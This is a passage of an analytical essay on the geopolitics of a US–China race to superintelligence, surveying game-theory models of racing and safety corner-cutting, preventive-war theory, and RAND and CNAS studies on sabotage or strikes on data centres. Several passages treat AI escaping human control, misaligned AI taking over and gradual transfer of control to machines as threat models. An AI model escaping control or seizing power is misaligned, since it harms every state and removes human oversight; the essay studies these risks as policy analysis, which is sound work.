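Rivals also have reason to fear a superintelligence because its makers may not be able to control it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that lost control of its AI while rushing for superiority would endanger every other state. Rendall and colleagues add that a race makes this more likely because it gives each side a reason to skimp on safety. In their view, the system itself could end up ruling all states, including the one that built it.

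The sceptics' arguments about nuclear weapons give little reassurance about an AI that escapes human control. Nuclear-armed submarines can deter a government because it wants to keep its cities, but an escaped AI may have none to lose. The size of the leading state's head start, whether one month or two years, would not matter much, nor would any promise it had made to leave its rivals alone. Fearon says he has no considered view on threats from AI that acts for itself, and his reassuring argument does not cover them.

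Holding back would not protect a rival either. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits helps preserve the peace, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* points out that in a race to AGI, waiting does nothing to reduce the chance that the other side causes a catastrophe. To reduce that chance, a state has to persuade the other side to slow down or force it to.

A rival state may fear that the leader will control its superintelligence and use it for conquest, or that the leader will lose control of it. The rival does not have to decide which is more likely, because it would suffer in either case. But a government will fear loss of control only if it believes that machines could escape human control and do enormous harm, and many officials do not believe this.

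### Acting on a false belief

Even if the sceptics are right, governments may not believe them. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the volume edited at RAND and Perry World House, argues that a state that feared a disarming strike might launch a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically infeasible. Belief that superintelligence would bring dominance could also affect how the leading state acts. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants played out an American response to AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government's normal procedures.

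A frightened nuclear power could take many steps short of attacking. It could build more warheads, plan to launch as soon as its sensors detected incoming missiles, or let junior officers fire if they lost contact with the capital. Each of these would make its deterrent harder to destroy but an accidental war more likely. In a crisis, both sides might then feel they had to strike first.

Something similar has already happened with missile defence. American interceptors cannot stop a large Russian attack, but Fearon notes that worry about what they might lead to seems to have helped persuade Moscow to develop Poseidon. In 2012 the chief of the Russian general staff, Nikolai Makarov, also said publicly that Russia might strike American missile-defence sites in Europe pre-emptively, but it never did. A government alarmed by a rival's superintelligence might likewise threaten an attack but build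 up its own forces instead.

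## The race as a game, and the case for and against running it

A government that fears a rival's superintelligence could attack the project or try to build superintelligence first. Whether racing makes sense depends partly on what the rival does, and the rival faces the same decision. Game theory, the mathematics of such linked decisions, can show which beliefs would lead Washington and Beijing to race and which would lead them to hold back, but not which beliefs they hold.

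### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

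A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to AI researchers' real position, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. With n teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, every team chooses complete safety. In either case the result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that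 no team can gain by changing its choice alone.

More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A wider range of skill means more, because cutting corners then makes less difference to who wins. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
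| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The danger is lowest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to hurry. Making skill public can raise or lower the danger compared with keeping it private, as the last two rows show. Extra teams generally add to the danger, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

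Some evidence suggests that competition erodes precautions. Miles Brundage, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, reports that leading companies now give outsiders a few days to a few weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held models back for many months. Better procedures explain part of the change. He also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do.

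The model leaves out two things that matter to governments. It lets teams be careful but gives them no way to agree to stop. And since e never goes above 1 and a disaster counts as 0, it never treats a disaster as worse than losing to a hated rival, though most people would consider human extinction worse.

### A race between two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, reduced the problem to two countries and one choice. Each country either develops AGI at a careful pace or races, which means going faster and spending less effort on reducing risk. One of them will get AGI first. The model needs four numbers:

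- A is what AGI is worth to the country that gets it first.
- B is what it is worth to the other country.
- c is the cost of the extra danger from racing, which both countries bear if either one races.
- x is a careful country's chance of coming first against a country that races, and is less than a half.

If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. The table gives a country's expected payoff when A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3.

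| What happens | Expected payoff | If c = 10 | If c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| It races alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 66 | 46 |
| It is careful and the rival races | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 34 | 14 |
| Both race | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 30 |

A country whose rival is careful gains by racing if (1 − x)A + xB − c is more than 0.5A + 0.5B. Moving the terms in A and B to one side gives

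(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is how much racing improves a country's prospects of coming first, and the right side is how much it adds to the danger. In the example, the left side is 0.2 × 80 = 16.

With c = 10, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival is careful, racing gets it 66 instead of 60, and if the rival races, 50 instead of 34. So both countries race and get 50 each, although both would have got 60 if they had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after two suspects who each do better by betraying the other but would both do better if neither did.

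With c = 30, racing against a careful rival yields only 46, less than being careful would, so a country that expects caution should be careful too. Against a rival that races, racing yields 30 and caution yields 14, so a country that expects a race should race. Mutual caution and mutual racing are both stable, which makes this a coordination problem. In this model, a country should be careful if the chance that its rival will be careful is at least 16/c. That threshold falls as the danger grows, from about 53% when c = 30 to 16% when c = 100.

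The result depends on the assumption that one racing country creates the whole danger, so a country facing a racer gets no safer by holding back. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the danger comes only if the racing country wins, so a careful country reduces the danger whenever it comes first. Under that assumption, with the same numbers, a country should hold back even against a racing rival once c is above about 53.

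Abraham and colleagues also assume that the two countries agree about the danger. Suppose instead that Washington puts c at 10 and Beijing puts it at 30. Washington races whatever Beijing does, so Beijing's best reply is to race as well, despite its greater fear of a catastrophe.

### Choosing again and again

Countries can change course, so Abraham and colleagues also let them choose repeatedly. If AGI does not arrive in a given round, which happens with probability p, the countries collect ordinary returns from the AI they already have and choose again. The game ends when AGI arrives.

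If each country has to stick to one policy throughout, the ordinary returns matter. Let C be what a country earns per round when both are careful and F what it would earn by racing alone. Mutual caution is stable if

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

With c = 10 and a 10% chance that AGI arrives in each round, the left side is about 0.67, so caution has to earn at least that much more per round than racing. This seems unlikely while customers pay most for the newest models. Raising c to 30 lowers the left side to about −1.6, so caution can be sustained even if racing earns up to about 1.6 more per round.

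Caution is easier to sustain if the countries can respond to each other. Under a rule called grim trigger, both are careful until one races, and after that both race for good. Suppose ordinary returns are the same whether or not the countries race. A country that breaks the rule benefits only if AGI arrives in that same round, before its rival reacts. The chance of that is 1 − p, so its expected gain is 16 × (1 − p). It loses c, because AGI will now arrive in a race. With c = 10, caution holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 62.5%. The same numbers produce a prisoner's dilemma when the countries choose only once.

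A round in this model is in effect the time a country needs to notice that its rival is racing and respond. Restraint is therefore most stable while AGI is some way off and cheating is easy to see. An intelligence explosion could make the chance of AGI arriving within a round very high, which would remove most of the deterrent. If both countries could foresee when that would happen, each would have a reason to race earlier, and cooperation might unravel well before then. Abraham and colleagues keep this chance, p, fixed and suggest letting it vary in later work.

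They list other simplifications. Haste could cause a small accident and a public backlash that slowed the racing country down. Coming second might be better than coming first, since the second country can learn from the first's mistakes. Either possibility would weaken the case for racing.

### Sabotage as one of the choices

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models a race in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. If they choose only once, their economies grow fastest when both cooperate, but in equilibrium both commit sabotage. Root then added repeated choices, pre-emptive strikes and powerful new weapons from an AGI breakthrough, each of which made the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation could appear once the model included shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse of AI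 or systems that pursue the wrong goals.

Repeating the game made matters worse in Root's analysis but could support caution in the model by Abraham and colleagues, so rivals who meet often enough do not always learn to cooperate.

Root's result partly supports the coercion argument, since rivals in the model have a motive for sabotage. But the argument holds only if the threat of sabotage also makes the leading state halt. In Root's equilibrium, both countries suffer actual sabotage rather than just the threat of it.

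### How bad a catastrophe has to be

A 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, accepts that a race could be a prisoner's dilemma but argues that this one probably isn't. Let W be the value of winning with an AI that does what its makers want, D the harm if the winner loses control, and q the chance that it does. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. A side that builds it alone gets (1 − q)W − qD on average. This is worse than nothing if

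q > W/(W + D).

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, restraint is the better reply to restraint when the chance of losing control is above 10%. If losing control is only as bad as winning is good, the chance has to be above 50%. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together or each can catch a rabbit alone, so each goes after the stag only if he trusts the other to do the same. RAND's coordination game has the same structure.

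The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose, so the essay is right that fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But the fear still makes cooperation harder. Suppose q = 20% and D = 9W. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back when it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If losing is four times as bad, it has to be at least 67% sure.

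The essay points out that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, which would make cooperation with China rational by their own estimates. But a president would sign the treaty, not their companies, and a president who put the chance at 1% would face different payoffs. One reader objected that leaders might value winning very highly, for instance if they expected superintelligence to keep them from dying of old age. That would raise W, and so raise the threshold.

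In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) describe a race in which one state can be ahead. In their model, racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, a figure they based on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing removes the risk but makes a state less likely to come first. They compare how bad a catastrophe would be with how valuable a safe win would be, and find four possible situations: both states race, both pause, both would pause if they trusted each other, or the leader pauses while the follower races.

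Suppose the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly confident about what it takes to succeed. The formulas then imply that both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each would pause only if it trusted the other to pause too. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, the first threshold drops to about 0.8.

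The result changes when one state is well ahead. If the leader would win nine times out of ten when both states make the same choice, and a catastrophe is between about 1.0 and 3.7 times as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader can slow down because it would probably still win, while the follower's only real chance is to cut corners. This fits poorly with the coercion argument, in which the follower demands a halt. It fits better with Beijing's rejection of American calls to slow down.

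Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the international AI safety summits and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and most of their evidence comes from before then. That evidence shows growing concern among scientists and the public more clearly than among the officials who would have to agree to a pause.

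### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the view they oppose in four premises:

1. Building AGI soon is feasible.
2. A state that alone controls AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. Other states' security depends on who gains that advantage.
4. Some other state is racing to AGI or is likely to.

Under this definition, a state is racing only if its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before others, so ordinary commercial competition does not qualify. Aschenbrenner's 2024 case for an American victory depends on all four premises.

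Supporters of racing usually accept that AGI could be dangerous, but they argue that slowing down would delay its benefits, which might include curing diseases and making everyone richer. They also argue that slowing AI down could slow safety research. Researchers may need advanced systems to work on, because methods that control a weak model may fail on a strong one, and advanced AI could do some of the safety research itself.

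Aschenbrenner added that a large lead would make the United States safer, because it could give up part of that lead to take precautions at the critical moment. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support. When all the competitors know one another's skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead in skill divided by enmity, up to complete safety. With full enmity, a lead of 0.3 leaves a 70% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.8 leaves 20%. But the lead has to be in skill, because a state that got ahead by dropping its precautions would lose its lead by restoring them.

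He also thought a treaty would be too fragile. In a passage that the prisoner's dilemma essay quotes, he argued that any government that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also understand the advantage of getting there first. He thought "breakout", a sudden dash by one side, would be too easy and too tempting. The repeated game supports his argument if an intelligence explosion could finish before the other side can react.

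Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, makes a different argument for speed. She thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because states do not know what their rivals have or intend and may assume the worst. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster route to AGI would shorten that period. AGI might then help leaders avoid wars by simulating how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

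Kreps's argument depends on rivals being able to roughly gauge each other's progress through published tests, computing scale or electricity use. She recognises that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up alone, and suggests small, verifiable steps. The collection's editors ask whether competition would make that openness less likely. Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage, writing in the same collection, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people. If he is closer to right, the uncertain period will be short even if states don't try to shorten it.

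Even if openness survived a race, it would not remove every danger. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows a rival is close takes fewer precautions. A state that could see it was losing would also have a clearer reason to attack. In October 1961 the United States publicly described how far ahead it was in nuclear weapons, and many historians think this helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba, which led to the 1962 crisis.

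### The case that racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and well informed. They argue that anyone who believes both premises should not want a race.

If the advantage is real, China might attack an American project. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons it might not. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might hide the project, but that would be difficult at the necessary scale. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be close and the Americans would have no lead to spend on safety. Better protection against spies would not solve the problem, because it would give China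 more reason to attack.

A system that could defeat every army would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of. Katzke and Futerman add that it would probably have to improve very quickly, since rivals would otherwise keep up, and that this would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even if the controls worked, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

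They conclude that the game is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their paper's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. The other two payoffs look reversed in print, where a state gets 2 for holding back alone and 0 for racing alone. With those numbers, holding back would always be best and trust would be unnecessary. If the two are swapped to match the text, a state should hold back if it is at least 11% sure that its rival will. That threshold is low because they chose 10 as the payoff for mutual restraint, so it illustrates their conclusion but isn't evidence for it.

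Another of their examples shows how a rational state could still race. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it believes would be just as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with survival would go ahead. They answer that cooperation can lower the 20%. If Washington could get it below 10%, for instance through an agreement it could verify, holding back would be safer.

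A supporter of racing can reply that much of this depends on what China would do. Beijing might decide that bombing a nuclear power's data centres was more dangerous than falling behind. The argument about power at home also supports better laws and oversight, which a country could adopt while racing, although haste and secrecy would make them harder to enforce. The argument about losing control is harder to answer because it applies even if no rival attacks.

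Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely less on any single danger and list five that could each kill at least 100 million people or be comparably bad: misaligned AI taking over, people using obedient AI to seize power, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of control to machines. Since these rest on different assumptions, someone who dismisses one still has to answer the others. But it is not equally clear that racing makes all of them worse. A gradual transfer of control could also happen if AI were developed more slowly, and a supporter of racing would say that the danger of someone misusing AGI is a reason to make sure the right country gets it.

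They accept that racing may be justified if a rival is certain to race, but they deny that China is certain to race and argue that American behaviour affects what China does. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that talk of a race could push China into one.

Rendall and colleagues also answer Aschenbrenner's argument about a large lead. His plan assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence, and that Washington could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. It also assumes that an American government with a large lead would use it to work on safety, but they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would have the right goals.

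### Changing the game

*The Manhattan Trap* shares Aschenbrenner's view that superintelligence would bring enormous power, but differs on what governments will do once they realise it. In the RAND model, that realisation raises both the prize for coming first, A − B, and the shared danger, c. If both became ten times as large, the countries would still be playing the same game. Aschenbrenner expects the prize to outweigh the danger, while Katzke and Futerman expect the opposite.

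Trump's public statements in 2026 imply a large prize and a small danger, while Xi's warnings about loss of control imply a large danger. If both leaders mean what they say, the United States would race and China would have to follow, even though China might have preferred mutual restraint.

Governments can try to change the payoffs. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States share its safety research, as it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing needs no treaty, and it helps both countries if they are already racing. In the RAND example, cutting c from 30 to 10 raises each racing country's payoff from 30 to 50. But sharing could also do harm, because safer racing is more tempting. Two countries that were holding back at c = 30 and getting 60 each would face a prisoner's dilemma at c = 10 and end up with 50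 each.

A country could instead make coming second less frightening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to prepare for advanced AI whoever builds it, without trying to win the race or slow it down. It recommends making the country's AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. In the RAND model, these preparations would raise B. With c = 10, raising B from 20 to 60 for both countries reduces the gain from racing from 16 to 8, which is less than the danger. Mutual caution then becomes stable, although each country still has to believe that the other will be careful. If only the United States prepared, China would still have the same reason to race as before.

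## When a state attacks before its rival grows too strong

Preparing for a rival's superintelligence makes it safer to wait. A government that doubts it can prepare well enough may consider attacking while it is still strong enough to succeed. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between Europe's great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". If Taylor was right, the coercion argument's second premise, that rivals would rather act than wait, fits how great powers have often behaved.

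### Why a coming shift in power can lead to war

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* describes a hypothetical country, Strongland, with an 80% chance of beating its neighbour, Weakville. If they divided what they were disputing roughly 80 to 20, both would avoid the losses of war.

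A coming shift in power can rule out such a deal even if neither side has secrets or wants war. The rising state has a commitment problem, because whatever it promises now, it will do better by demanding more once it is stronger. The declining state can foresee this, and in Fearon's account it attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be invaded. Fearon points out that if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia in 1990, it would not have invaded the United States next, but it would have controlled enough oil to have great leverage over American policy.

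The theory therefore requires less fear than the coercion argument does. Beijing might attack because it expected to have to accept American terms on trade, Taiwan and the South China Sea indefinitely, even if it did not think an American superintelligence threatened its survival.

In 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared that as Russia's army grew, Russia could back the Slavs of the Balkans more forcefully, which might break up the Austro-Hungarian Empire from within. Russia could in principle have promised restraint in the Balkans in return for peace, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making.

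### A two-period example

Suppose two states share a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes the prize in both, and each side loses 0.1 from the fighting. The declining state has a 0.6 chance of winning in the first period but only a 0.1 chance in the second. In each period the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state accepts it or fights.

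For the declining state, fighting now is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1. If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. In the second period, fighting would be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so the declining state would have no reason to refuse an offer of nothing. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1, so the declining state attacks.

The rising state gets 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.7 from the war, so both states would have done better under a binding agreement that gave the rising state 0.8 and the declining state 1.2. But the declining state can collect at most 1 in the first period, so it would have to trust its rival to hand over the remaining 0.2 later.

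If the war costs 0.5 instead of 0.1, fighting is worth only 0.7. The rising state can easily offer more than that in the first period, so the declining state waits.

That result can change if the second period matters more than the first, as it would if it stood for all the years after the shift in power. If the second period counts w times as much as the first, fighting is worth 0.6 × (1 + w) minus the cost of the war. With a cost of 0.5, this is more than 1 when w is above 1.5.

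| Weight of the second period (w) | Cost of war | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 |

Fearon's own model has no last period. Let p<sub>1</sub> be the rising state's chance of winning before the shift and p<sub>2</sub> its chance afterwards, c the cost of war to the declining state, and δ the value of each period relative to the one before. The declining state attacks if

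δp<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> > c(1 − δ)<sup>2</sup>.

The right side shrinks quickly as δ approaches 1, because a patient state sets a single war against a very long peace. With the chances of winning used above, a state that values each period half as much as the last attacks only if war costs less than 0.2. If it values each period at 90% of the last, it attacks at any cost below 5, which is half the value of the entire stream of prizes. (The second figure allows for the fact that the rising state cannot demand more than the whole prize.)

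Belief in superintelligence would change several of these numbers in ways that make war more likely. A leader who held that belief would expect a large shift in power, and one who thought superintelligence would settle who runs the world for centuries would put enormous weight on the later periods.

### Nuclear war, bargaining power and speed

In Fearon's formula, war has a fixed cost that patience can make trivial. That is a poor description of a nuclear war, whose survivors would be poorer for generations. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumes instead that war destroys a share, d, of everything the two sides would otherwise have divided from then on. He finds that war becomes unavoidable when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, meaning what the two sides save by not fighting. If the rising state's chance of winning goes up by Δ, and both states care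 mainly about the long run, the condition is

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy 10% of the prize, a rise of a little over 11 percentage points in the rival's chance of winning is enough to justify an attack. If war would destroy a third, the rise has to exceed 50 points. If it would destroy half or more, no rise is large enough, because a chance of winning cannot rise by more than 100 points. An all-out nuclear war between the United States and China could well destroy more than half of what either government values, so by this reckoning Beijing should wait.

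Whether the declining state attacks depends on who sets the terms after the shift. In this version of Powell's model, the declining state makes the offers, so it gives up only what its rival could win by fighting. Suppose it also made the offers in the two-period example, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. The rising state could get 0.8 in the second period through war, so the declining state could keep 0.2. Waiting would then be worth up to 1.2, and the declining state would no longer attack. If the rising state sets the terms, a sufficiently patient declining state attacks even when war would destroy half of everything. A state with superintelligence would probably set the terms, so Fearon's assumption that the rising state does so is more realistic here than Powell's.

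A state might also hope to damage its rival's data centres without causing a nuclear war. The expected cost of sabotage is then mostly the chance of escalation multiplied by the damage a nuclear war would do. Suppose that w is 3, that sabotage has a 0.6 chance of success and that nuclear war would cost 10. With a 10% chance of escalation, sabotage is worth 2.4 − 1 = 1.4, which beats waiting. With a 20% chance, it is worth 0.4, which does not. A government's choice could depend on a difference in the chance of escalation that no intelligence agency could measure.

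The speed of the shift matters as much as its size, because Powell compares the surplus with how far power moves in one period, which is roughly the time the states need to strike a new bargain. If war would destroy 10% of the prize, a shift of 50 points in one year leads to war, but the same shift spread evenly over ten years does not, because the rising state can make concessions along the way. An intelligence explosion that took months would therefore be much more dangerous than slow progress to the same point.

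A declining state would also have less reason to attack now if it could still fight effectively later. Fearon observes that it would have no need to attack now if it could commit itself to resisting its rival's future demands. A nuclear arsenal that survives the shift helps it make that commitment. If superintelligence would weaken China's arsenal without making it useless, as seems more likely, China has less to fear than the fall from 0.6 to 0.1 suggests.

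These models leave out the confusion of a real crisis. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians without giving away its plans. Rendall and colleagues expect similar mistakes with AI, because nobody can count it like planes or missiles and tests of its abilities are unreliable. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks.

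Better information would not always prevent war, though. Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted, and Powell uses this case to show that some states would fight even if they understood each other perfectly. Clear evidence that the United States was close to superintelligence could likewise make China more willing to fight.

### The RAND framework

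In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied this kind of reasoning to AGI. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and reached the same conclusion in a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. According to extracts in Import AI, they consider four variables: what shift in power a state expects, how well each way of preventing it would work, what downsides each would have, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway.

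The expected shift in power is the hardest to estimate for AGI, because it depends on whether AI starts to speed up AI research. A Chinese leader who expected an intelligence explosion next year might see reason to fight over who had AGI first, while one who expected AGI to spread gradually, as electricity did, would see little.

An AI program would be much harder to attack than a reactor. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by another RAND researcher, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A smaller attack might delay the rival by a few months. That would help little if the attacker were five years behind, but an attacker three months behind might be able to take the lead.

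The consequences of an attack range from a diplomatic row over a cyberattack to the loss of cities. They also include economic losses, because the two countries trade with each other and companies around the world depend on American data centres.

A state that thinks war is coming anyway has more reason to start it while its odds of winning are good. Current evidence on whether war is coming gives the clearest reason to wait. According to CNAS, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, which suggests that neither government has given up on peace.

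Burdette and Demelash say the risk of an attack depends on what leaders believe and may not stay low. In a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI, they say an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last. According to the newsletter, officials who do not understand how powerful AI may become cannot prepare for it, but convincing them could make an attack more likely.

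Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This is the finding that fits worst with the coercion argument. There are good reasons to think they are right. Before anyone has AGI, a government that attacked would be risking war over something that might not work. A state that already has AGI knows what it stands to lose and may have better weapons to defend its position. In the bargaining models, the monopolist is the declining state because its advantage will shrink when its rival catches up.

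If they are right, rivals are less likely to attack the leading state than the coercion argument suggests, and the leading state is more likely to attack its rivals. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly, so even attacks by the leading state may be rare. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* classifies the preventive actions a state might take, both when it is about to lose the race and when it has won and faces challenges to its dominance.

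Other assessments of the risk differ, and they also depend on what people believe. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's theory to argue that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war, though the war it describes would be preventive. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that such a war should be unlikely, because armies adapt to each other and even a perfect intelligence would face many of the obstacles that make decisive victory so rare between great powers today. But the essay says this prediction holds only to the extent that policymakers share its view of war. Two people could therefore read the same intelligence report and recommend opposite things if one had read the sceptics and the other had read Aschenbrenner.

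### RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise

Policy exercises give some idea of how people with different beliefs would choose. Predd and colleagues ran a scenario called "Two Moonshots" six times for RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor, and participants had to recommend a course of action to the US President.

The participants first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asked for direct government support because it had passed a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI. The participants therefore had to judge whether the Chinese deadline was realistic and whether the American company's claim was just a sales pitch.

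Many of their proposals were about building faster. They often favoured more investment and looser energy rules, and looked for ways to give the companies government data, some of it classified. They also wanted the government to be able to tell quickly whether AGI would give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. Belief in such an advantage is what matters most in Burdette and Demelash's analysis.

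Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American work or acting against China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. How strongly participants believed in a first-mover advantage also affected how seriously they took options that could make relations with China less stable in a crisis.

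This supports the idea that beliefs about AGI drive the choice, at least among people who are asked to think about it for a day. It is much weaker evidence about war, because the participants were advising an American president about a Chinese project that was still a plan, and they knew that nobody would die if they were wrong. It is also no evidence of how Chinese officials would respond to an American project, which is the case that matters most to the coercion argument.

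### The CNAS study and strikes on Chinese data centres

On 27 August 2026 CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI*, in which Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, assumes that AGI exists or is about to. He divides the period into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. The coercion argument is about the second phase. Stokes warns that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or if outsiders cannot see it. A government waiting for the right moment to act might then never recognise that moment.

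He does not think AGI would automatically make a country dominant. It would first have to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes there would be no workable way to turn it into power. The shift in power would therefore be slower and less certain, which would make a preventive attack harder to justify.

Even so, he advises Washington to use a scenario exercise to work out when and how it might act against a Chinese AGI project. He also wants a better way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, and a diplomatic channel with China that covers AGI.

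Stokes was more specific at an online event around the same time, where he said that the United States should start preparing for scenarios in which it might need extreme measures, including espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres, to stop China from reaching AGI. He said the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, among others, should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps. Press reports also quoted him as saying that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions" but that bombing them "would cross a major threshold" in relations with China. Hotznplotzn, a commenter on an online forum, looked for these remarks in the study and could not find them.

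Some reactions treated preparation as a proposal to attack. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, classed the idea as a hazard that could plausibly lead to severe harm and said it was widely criticised as reckless. The entry is AI-generated and names no critics, so it is poor evidence of how widespread the criticism was.

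The study is better evidence that a mainstream Washington think tank takes the option seriously than that the government is likely to use it. Governments plan for many wars they never fight, and American officials studied attacks on China's nuclear sites in the 1960s before deciding against them. But Chinese planners also read American think tank reports, and headlines about strikes could persuade some of them that conflict is inevitable. By Burdette and Demelash's reasoning, that would make an attack by either side more likely.

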